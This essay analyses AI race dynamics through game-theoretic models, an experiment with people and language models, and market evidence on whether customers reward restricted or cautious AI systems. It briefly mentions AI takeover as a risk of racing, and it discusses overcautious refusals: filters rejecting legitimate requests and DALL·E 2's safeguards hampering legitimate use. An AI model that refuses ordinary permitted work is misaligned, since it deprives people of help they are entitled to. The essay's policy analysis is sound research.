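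Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in a single number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant annual risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, then each dollar of current annual profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) under joint pacing and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) under joint racing. Pacing is worth more when

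λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If advancing together at full speed raises profits by 10 percent a year and g is 0.5, pacing firms' profits grow by 5 percent a year, so joint pacing is better than joint racing once the effective hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. As g approaches zero, pacing firms' profits hardly grow and the threshold approaches 10 percent. A restriction whose boundary never moves resembles this limiting case. These percentages are illustrative, since Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate growth or risk.

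Even if both firms prefer pacing, they may not end up doing it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three regions:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

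In the low-risk region, either firm can abandon pacing and race. The level of danger depends on the faster firm, so a firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that slows down alone gets only a short period of safety and loses ground. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then races, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. Racing at once earns 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so the leader races.

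The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down against a determined racer loses the full return on its own capability, α, and its rival does not slow down in exchange. If α is 30 percent and β is 20 percent, the cutoffs are as follows.

| Speed of the safety threshold, g | Only racing below an effective hazard of | Only pacing above an effective hazard of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 3% |
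| 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 27% |
| Approaching 0 | 10% | 30% |

The range in which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other is 5 to 15 percent when g is 0.5, and 10 to 30 percent when the threshold hardly moves. So a slow-moving threshold makes pacing harder to start and widens the range in which mistrust can ruin it.

These regions assume that firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the race. If firms can respond to its whole history, they can sustain permanent pacing in the middle region by threatening to race forever once either speeds up, provided the danger has a suitable upper limit. In the low-risk region, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing is the only possible outcome if r + λ also exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). With the figures above, r + λ would have to exceed 130 percent a year. At ordinary rates, the firms might therefore find some arrangement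 other than racing, but not permanent joint pacing.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. The follower races until it catches up, while the leader waits or advances only as fast as the threshold rises. If the technology is already far above the threshold, waiting takes too long and the leader keeps racing. The danger continues during a pause, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

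### Hidden progress

A firm can also race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees the capability only at deployment. A firm that races during the lag builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. In the middle region, if the danger also has an upper limit below (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain joint pacing only if the lag is short enough.

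For example, with α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 15 percent and a constant risk above the threshold, the firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 5.8 years if the risk is 10 percent a year. If the risk is 6 percent, the longest workable lag is one year, so each firm needs to detect the other's racing sooner when racing is less dangerous.

Firms that keep observing each other can respond to a rival's sprint with their own, and the prospect of that response discourages both from starting. Information about rivals therefore reduces the danger, and outside evaluators who report on a firm's internal systems would shorten the delay before rivals can respond. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information increases the danger because teams make one irrevocable choice, so news that a rival is close can only make them more reckless.

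### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a repeated race between two players. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

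The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner could then lose all its points in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A losing player kept its earlier points however many risks it had taken.

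The expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the average length, show how tempting a little risk was.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

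Even at the highest setting, one unsafe choice against a rival who never took a risk raised the expected payoff from 59 to 99. That one choice was enough to win the prize and added only a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent conditions, and unsafe choices were common in all three risk conditions. Participants' attitudes to risk, tested separately, did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, drawn from 172 pairs. In their fullest analysis, when a player was level with their opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round raised the odds that the player would choose unsafe development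 by about 83 percent.

The evidence that players take more risks when they are behind is weaker than the paper's title implies, and weaker than the evidence that they respond to an opponent's risk-taking. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant without players' first choices. For a player who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect of a lead had the opposite sign. The finding came from a search after the planned tests had failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

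A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. The experiment shows that people will risk a setback to themselves to win, but it did not test whether they hold back when a rival would suffer too.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race and found that they used more extreme strategies than people had. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond very differently to an opponent or to falling behind. In versions with three to five players, unsafe play did not consistently rise or fall with the number of competitors. The payoffs in these versions favored risk. With five players, for example, each lost 0.2 points a round if all chose safe and gained 0.8 if all chose unsafe.

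It is unclear how strategic the models' choices were. Some could recall the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Relabeling the two actions sometimes changed later choices, even though the game was the same. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. If a firm asked such a model for advice during a race, the answer might depend on the wording of the question.

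### What changes when states compete

Courts and regulators can enforce a bargain between firms in one country, but states have no common enforcer. States also have more to lose, since a firm that falls behind can close or sell its assets, while a government may fear conquest. One state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another into doing the same, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma.

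Secrecy adds to the competitive pressure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often imprecise. Two governments could each believe they were ahead, or each fear they were about to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, L could be long. The model also leaves out war, though Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

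Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might strike first if it expected AI to let a rival find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. They report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could stop even an AI far more capable than people from doing this. But fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis even if that fear was unjustified.

### A race in which disaster does not deter

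The bleakest of the recent models comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to building AGI worth V. Deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is safe, in which case the leader gets a share 1 − S of the value and the follower gets S. Otherwise, both suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

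Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. Deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

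Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. The players rush to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 62.5. A worse disaster, with D = 1,000, widens the range of V in which they act against their own interests, because they still rush above 12.5 but deployment is worthwhile only above 262.5.

The danger can even speed up these races. Tan adds a "saviour premium" of D(π_self − π_rival) to the advantage of going first when a player thinks its system is safer than its rival's. With safety probabilities of 0.8 for the player's system and 0.7 for the rival's, and D = 200, the premium is 20. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the player would rather deploy first even if AGI had no economic value.

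### A race that self-interest can stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause and make it as safe as possible. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does harm C to each state, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

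Racing multiplies a state's odds of winning against a pausing rival by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, two equal states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both pause, but a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time. The formulas also give two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe.

| Two equally capable states | A state pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races, when C is above |
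|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good and each state trusts the other to keep the pause. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds.

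When states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while its rival races, which is the outcome that most worries critics of restraint. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides took equal care, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. The leader does best by pausing and the rival does best by racing, which raises the rival's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader accepts this because racing would add more danger than a better chance of winning is worth.

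Roussel and colleagues list several limits of their model. It has only two states, each state chooses only once, and the contest ends when one succeeds. The model also leaves out how either state could check that the other had paused. Their result concerns whether a pause would serve a state's interests, but whether states could carry one out depends on more than that.

### The philosophical case against racing

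*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should build AGI as fast as it can out of self-interest. This view assumes that AGI is possible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate the world), that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some rival is racing or will. Supporters add that faster progress would help safety researchers, who need advanced systems to study.

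Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with payoffs in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

They argue that the 2 is too high. A race would make several separate catastrophes more likely, including AI takeover, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Better alignment techniques would directly address only AI takeover. A race would also leave too little time for laws and political agreements. Much safety research also depends on being able to stop, since there is little point in discovering that a system is dangerous if nobody will delay its release.

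They therefore reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the dominant strategy, because 1 is better than the 0 a country gets by holding back alone. The conclusion changes if a country can influence its rival. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the country races, but may hold back if the country holds back. At the original payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the rival reciprocates more than two-thirds of the time. With the lower payoff, more than one-third is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these fractions illustrate only the direction of the argument.

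They also doubt that the first country to build an advanced system would dominate the others. Such a system might dominate today's militaries but not a rival whose AI was a few months behind. A country that falls behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centers. If so, winning the race would bring less advantage than supporters of racing assume.

### Where the models part ways

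The main disagreement is about what happens if one side waits. In Tan's model, the other side deploys for certain, so waiting cannot prevent a disaster. Let p be the probability that the rival deploys if this player waits, and assume both get nothing if neither deploys. With S = 0, the value at which a player prefers to go first becomes

V = (I + (1 − p)(1 − π)D)/π.

In the earlier example, the value needed is 12.5 when p = 1, 17.5 when p = 0.9 and 37.5 when p = 0.5. The size of the disaster, D, cancels out only at p = 1. At p = 0.9, when there is a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, raising D from 200 to 2,000 raises the value needed from 17.5 to 62.5. A large enough disaster can therefore deter a player who sees some chance that both would hold back.

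Tan defends the stronger assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way. In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first, but Tan says that their players are still choosing whether to start a race. His description may fit the last days before deployment, but it is less convincing for years of development, when each side can watch the other and change course. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would put p well below 1.

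The size of the prize also matters. Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. With the illustrative figures above (I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200), his formulas imply that the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 44 percent of the value. Roussel and colleagues treat the winner's advantage as a variable, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think it may be modest. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimates of such quantities with sliders. This is a sensible approach because the conclusion depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured.

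### Waiting compared with giving something up for good

Developers that pause can recover some of the lost profits later, but under a lasting restriction on outcomes they can't recover any unless the boundary moves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lasting restriction therefore pushes g toward zero and raises the hazard needed for pacing in the example from 5 to 10 percent a year. If developers moved the boundary as people gained experience, competitors would press them to move it faster.

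The restriction also sacrifices less growth than pacing does. A firm that paces holds back its whole capability, while a restricted firm can keep improving its methods and forgoes only the growth that depends on unfamiliar outcomes. If that is a fifth of the 10 percent annual growth from advancing together, the firm forgoes 2 percent a year, and an effective hazard just above 2 percent would make joint restraint worthwhile even if the boundary never moved. The share would probably rise as familiar opportunities ran out.

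The most serious mismatch is that an unfamiliar outcome need not harm the rival who causes it. In these models, self-interest leads to restraint because both sides lose if things go wrong. But a firm might make a fortune from a society of edited digital minds, and a government might regard such a society as progress. For such a rival, the effective hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model is zero, so permanent joint pacing fails at any value of g below 1. The cost C in the model by Roussel and colleagues would also be zero, which is below every threshold in the table above for equal states. Shared danger can therefore support a restriction only against the unfamiliar outcomes that both sides fear.

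Unfamiliar outcomes may also be harder to detect. Rivals can test a system's capability before its release, but an unfamiliar outcome may emerge from many ordinary decisions over decades, as in the earlier example of firms gradually automating nearly all work. By the time the result is visible, the lag may far exceed the one to six years that pacing could tolerate in the numerical example.

The people who care most about the restriction are also tempted to race. If π is the chance that a developer's victory leads to a familiar world, Tan's saviour premium is largest for a developer who dreads unfamiliar outcomes and distrusts its rival. That developer may plan to drop the restriction until it has won and then restore it. Its rivals cannot tell this plan from an ordinary bid for dominance, so they have strong reason to speed up.

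## Whether customers reward restricted systems

In a commercial market, an AI system with fewer restrictions gains nothing from an advantage that buyers do not want or cannot see. Whether a restricted system keeps its customers depends on what they value and how easily they can switch.

### How an alignment tax loses customers

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who helped develop the language model InstructGPT at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. These roughly match Kokotajlo's performance, cost and date. Leike guesses that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost does not depend on the size of the model, so a developer with large sales can spread it over many customers, whereas a performance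 tax affects every use.

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax as the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match its unaligned version. If the model has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent, which counts the first attempt as extra.) But if a customer wants an outcome that a restriction forbids, no amount of computing power will supply it. A restricted system's tax could therefore be close to zero for most customers and effectively infinite for the few who want forbidden outcomes.

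In the pricing model of *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each buyer pays only for a model that meets their minimum quality, so lower quality loses sales. If these minimums range evenly from 50 to 100, for example, a model of quality 90 can sell to 80 percent of buyers, while one that is 10 percent worse, at 81, can sell to 62 percent. The weaker model can sell to over a fifth fewer buyers even without a competitor. If a rival offers quality 90 at the same price, those buyers have a reason to switch too.

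The developer could instead pay for the extra computing itself. If it earns $100 from a customer and spends $70, a 10 percent rise in costs reduces its profit from $30 to $23. The customer sees no change, but the developer has almost a quarter less to reinvest, which can turn a fixed gap with competitors into a widening one. If it had been spending $95, it would lose money on every sale. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who connect their software to one model can easily switch to another.

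Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, partly support him. *State of AI* (2026) reports that modest changes in quality or speed can shift shares of programming work from week to week. Even among two unusually loyal groups, those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, only about 40 percent remained after five months. According to the study, they stayed because these models were the first to solve a problem they had. Price had fairly little effect on demand, though, so customers may accept a restriction that raises the price more readily than one that makes the answers worse. Switching is especially easy on OpenRouter, and companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

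Leike's example of a performance tax is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It launched with cautious safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, spread more widely. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

A restricted system could lose customers because of the same kind of false alarm. Suppose one request in 100 would lead to an unfamiliar outcome, and a filter rejects that request but also 5 percent of the other 99. About five of every six rejections would be mistakes. A developer could reduce these mistakes by predicting outcomes more accurately, without loosening the restriction.

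A very large tax can be acceptable for some uses of AI because the system does not compete for customers. Leike's example is AI that does alignment research for its own developer. If that research would normally cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to only 11 percent. A developer could therefore use a restricted system for such work even if customers always chose its competitors.

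### Constraints that customers pay for

One reply to the competitive objection is that constraints can create the value customers pay for. After its initial training, a language model can continue a text in countless ways, most of them useless to a business. Training it to follow instructions narrows what it is likely to write. According to Leike, human judges on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given examples of the task.

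*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that other safety methods could also make AI more capable, a gain some writers call an alignment windfall. The essay's main example is RLHF, which made models both safer and more useful, so even developers with little interest in safety adopted it. It also cites a 2022 report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that its alignment training reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. Another example is rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. MONA's better code in the test-writing experiment also supports this argument.

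Readers of the essay objected that the gains come from only part of the training. One doubted that a model trained only for helpfulness, and not for harmlessness, would be less capable, and noted that customers complain about refusals. Another argued that alignment research can make AI more useful on average without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. The essay's defenders accepted the second point.

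A rival can copy the parts of a restricted model that customers value and leave out the restrictions. Suppose a raw model is worth $10 a month to a customer, instruction training adds $30, and refusals subtract $2. The aligned product is worth $38, but a rival's product with the same instruction training and no refusals is worth $40. Competition therefore puts pressure on developers to drop the refusals, even though instruction training and refusals together make the product worth $28 more than the raw model.

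To show that restricting a system to familiar outcomes makes it more attractive to customers (a "negative tax"), researchers would need to compare two systems with the same model, training and computing power, only one of which was restricted. The unrestricted system would be allowed to use every technique developed for the restricted one, including forecasts of consequences. The tasks would need to include some where the most profitable result was unfamiliar. The tax would be negative if customers who had used both systems preferred the restricted one at the same price. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

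A restricted system could win such a test if customers valued the restriction as a promise. A hospital might pay more for a scheduling system that cannot reorganize its wards in ways no doctor has seen, even if the supplier would profit from the reorganization. A rival that keeps the option to make such changes cannot offer the same assurance. But the hospital is paying for protection against surprises in its own wards, and may care much less about unfamiliar outcomes elsewhere.

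### What buyers prefer and what they can see

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of about 2,400 people on AI agents, suggests that trust helps to sell a product but may not raise its price. Each one-unit increase in trust in AI went with 1.45 times the odds of being willing to pay anything for a one-time purchase, and 1.52 times the odds for a subscription. An odds ratio of 1.45 would raise a 50 percent chance of paying to 59 percent. Among people willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount. These are correlations between attitudes and hypothetical payments, and trust in AI is broader than a preference for restricted systems.

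Choice experiments can measure preferences more directly. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent was shown two hypothetical AI plans six times and each time chose one or neither. The plans differed in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored content, but not in capability or in the outcomes the AI could pursue. Researchers could use the same design to estimate how much of a discount buyers would demand for a restricted system, or how much extra they would pay for one.

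Some companies might choose a weaker system even without a discount. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that keeps an older AI because it cannot safely control a more capable one. AI's value to the firm first falls and then rises as capability increases, so the best choice is either the old system or the most advanced one. This could favor restricted systems if they are easier to control. But the model covers a single firm without competitive pressure, and better controls would remove the firm's reason to wait.

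Buyers can reward only the qualities they can detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared companies that run the same openly available models. Higher-priced providers were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict answer quality or availability. Over 43 days, the cheapest provider of good answers changed even though prices rarely did, partly because quality at some providers fell without notice.

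Customers can test a system's current answers much more easily than they can check whether it would refuse to help bring about an unfamiliar society in 20 years. A developer could advertise such a restriction and quietly weaken it, and honest developers would then struggle to charge for a genuine one. Outside inspections could help if customers cared about the result.

### Abilities nobody buys and products nobody has seen

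Another reply is that some dangerous abilities have no buyer. A factory owner has no use for an AI that plans billions of years ahead to fill the universe with paperclips, so a developer would lose little by leaving out that ability. This is convincing for extreme goals, but it does not cover unfamiliar outcomes that result from things people want, as in the earlier example of firms that each automate a few more jobs. The company staffed by a billion digital minds might also find plenty of customers.

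How much a restricted developer gives up depends partly on how much economic growth comes from new kinds of products. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2016), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, estimated that share for private nonfarm businesses in the United States. They could not observe innovation directly across the economy, so they inferred it from where jobs appeared and disappeared. In their model, a firm that improves its own product gains a few workers, while a firm that takes over a competitor's product causes larger shifts in employment. Growth in total employment indicates how many new products have appeared.

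| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improve their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Firms improve on and take over others' products | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New kinds of products | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

These shares are uncertain. Firms that grew by less than a factor of three accounted for 36 percent of job creation in the 2003–2013 data, but 21 percent in the model. *Innovative Growth Accounting* (Klenow and Li, 2020), which used individual workplaces to represent products, also attributed about 60 percent of growth to firms improving their own products, but attributed 27 percent to new products and 13 percent to takeovers.

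Suppose a restricted economy gives up all growth from new products and keeps everything else. If its rival grows by 2 percent a year and new products account for 27 percent of that growth, the restricted economy grows about 0.54 percentage points a year more slowly. It would take about 400 years to fall from half of the two economies' combined output to a tenth. If AI raised the rival's growth to 30 percent a year and the share from new products stayed the same, the gap would be 8.1 percentage points and the fall would take 27 years. The slow decline at past growth rates is reassuring only if AI does not make the economy grow much faster.

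The categories also fit the restriction poorly. Garcia-Macia and colleagues suggest that a new Walmart store can count as a new product, although shoppers are already familiar with stores. Each new version of an AI model would count as an improvement to an existing product, even if it led to a society nobody had experienced. Improvements also depend on earlier inventions, so a firm barred from creating a new kind of product could miss decades of growth from improving it. The calculation above leaves out that loss.

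### Concentrated markets without much slack

A small alignment tax drives a firm out of business only if competition is intense. In early 2023 it was reasonable to expect a few cautious technology companies to dominate AI and stop competing hard. OpenAI had waited months to release GPT-4, and Google had many unreleased language models. Companies in such a market could accept lower performance without losing much.

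By 2026 parts of the market were concentrated. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured demand for a set of openly available models that other companies host. The most popular model family received 32 percent of requests, and the top five received 87 percent. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, was 0.202, about the same as in a market with five equal competitors. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* also found that people's choices of a main assistant were highly concentrated.

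Concentration did not reduce competition as expected. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of programming spending rose from about 2 to 8 percent in the second half of 2025, while Anthropic's fell below 60 percent for the first time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026. He considers this disappointing by the company's standards and blames it partly on models that compared poorly with its rivals'. A few large companies can still compete fiercely when most of their potential customers have yet to choose a supplier.

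Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much an AI company could afford to spend on restricting its systems. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue, and had an operating loss of $693 million. If a restriction had raised those costs by 10 percent, the loss would have more than doubled to about $1.6 billion. Mowshowitz says the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could have covered the larger loss. But he also says it has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing, which it can pay only if it keeps growing quickly.

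The company did use some of its slack to be cautious. According to The Indian Express, it delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. But a delay is less of a competitive disadvantage than a lasting restriction. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company that believes this is unlikely to accept a restriction that slows its research, even if it has few competitors. Governments could ease the pressure by placing the same burden on every supplier, but that depends on whether the law reaches them all.

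### A cautious developer that kept growing

Anthropic's sales are also limited evidence that buyers do not seem to avoid developers who advertise caution. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports sales of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as they had a year before, according to The Indian Express.

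This growth shows that a developer can talk about danger and restrict some uses of its models without driving most buyers away, but it does not show that caution attracted them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Many of these customers use Claude to write software, where they can see for themselves how well it works. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so total revenue partly reflects a few large decisions. Nobody knows how fast a less cautious Anthropic would have grown. Its models are also not restricted to familiar outcomes, so customers did not have to give up the results that such a restriction would forbid.

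CNA reports that the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift limits on how the department could use its technology. This dispute resembles a restriction on outcomes more closely than Anthropic's general reputation for caution does, because the limits applied to uses the customer wanted. Most customers lack the department's power to punish a supplier, but a restricted developer might lose government business in particular, since governments are among the buyers most likely to want decisive new forms of power.

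### Harms that customers do not bear

Buyers punish harms that they suffer and can trace to the product. If an AI system deletes a company's records, the company can cancel its contract. Buyers have less reason to act when the harm falls on other people. Suppose a restricted system costs $110 and an unrestricted one costs $100 but does $50 of harm to outsiders. A buyer who ignores outsiders saves $10 by choosing the unrestricted system. The buyer would choose the restricted one only if they were willing to pay more than 20 cents to prevent each dollar of harm to others.

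Customers do not notice some of the harms they suffer. Anthropic's filing, as quoted in The New Republic, says the effects of regular AI use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood. If people gradually lose the ability to judge a product, the market may reward the product that harmed them. Investors do not correct for this, since companies write filings to tell them about risks to their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies need a second prospectus to describe the risks to everyone else.

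Liability can make a developer or its customer pay for harm to others, and insurance can turn that risk into a regular cost. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million in damage for which its owner is liable. A fair annual premium would be $100,000. If a restriction cut the chance to 0.2 percent, the premium would fall to $20,000, and the owner would gain from the restriction if it cost less than $80,000 a year.

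Liability works less well for the largest harms. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites a report that Anthropic says a catastrophe could cause damages too large for it to insure. If a disaster cost $5 trillion and the responsible company was worth $1.5 trillion, the company would go bankrupt and other people would bear at least 70 percent of the loss. The company would therefore spend too little on preventing the disaster, even if courts worked perfectly.

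Insurers would find unfamiliar outcomes particularly hard to price because they have no past claims to go by. They also need a loss that a court will recognize. A court can assess the damage from a failed power grid but may be unable to decide whether a society of edited digital minds has injured anyone.

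## Restraint by developers and agreements with rivals

Few customers will pay to prevent harm to strangers, so restraint may have to come from developers, acting alone or by agreement. In 2026 leading AI companies paused training, withheld a new model and promised to admit independent evaluators. One of them also dropped its best-known safety pledge. None of these decisions was about restricting AI systems to familiar outcomes.

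### A pledge that came to depend on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

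In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the competitive objection, and it comes from a company that had promised to pause anyway. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, so the expectation that rivals would continue was enough to end the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

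The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also commits Anthropic to delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the case the competitive objection describes. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

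The cost of the protections also mattered. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the change that it acted alone, and at reasonable cost, when it introduced safeguards against weapons misuse by groups with modest resources. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's original policy. But some protections for more advanced models might be impossible without collective action. The research organization RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic kept the protections it could provide alone and made the most demanding ones depend on what others did.

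Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. A developer that promised to avoid unfamiliar outcomes would probably find its promise even harder to apply, because no laboratory test can show whether people are able to judge a future society.

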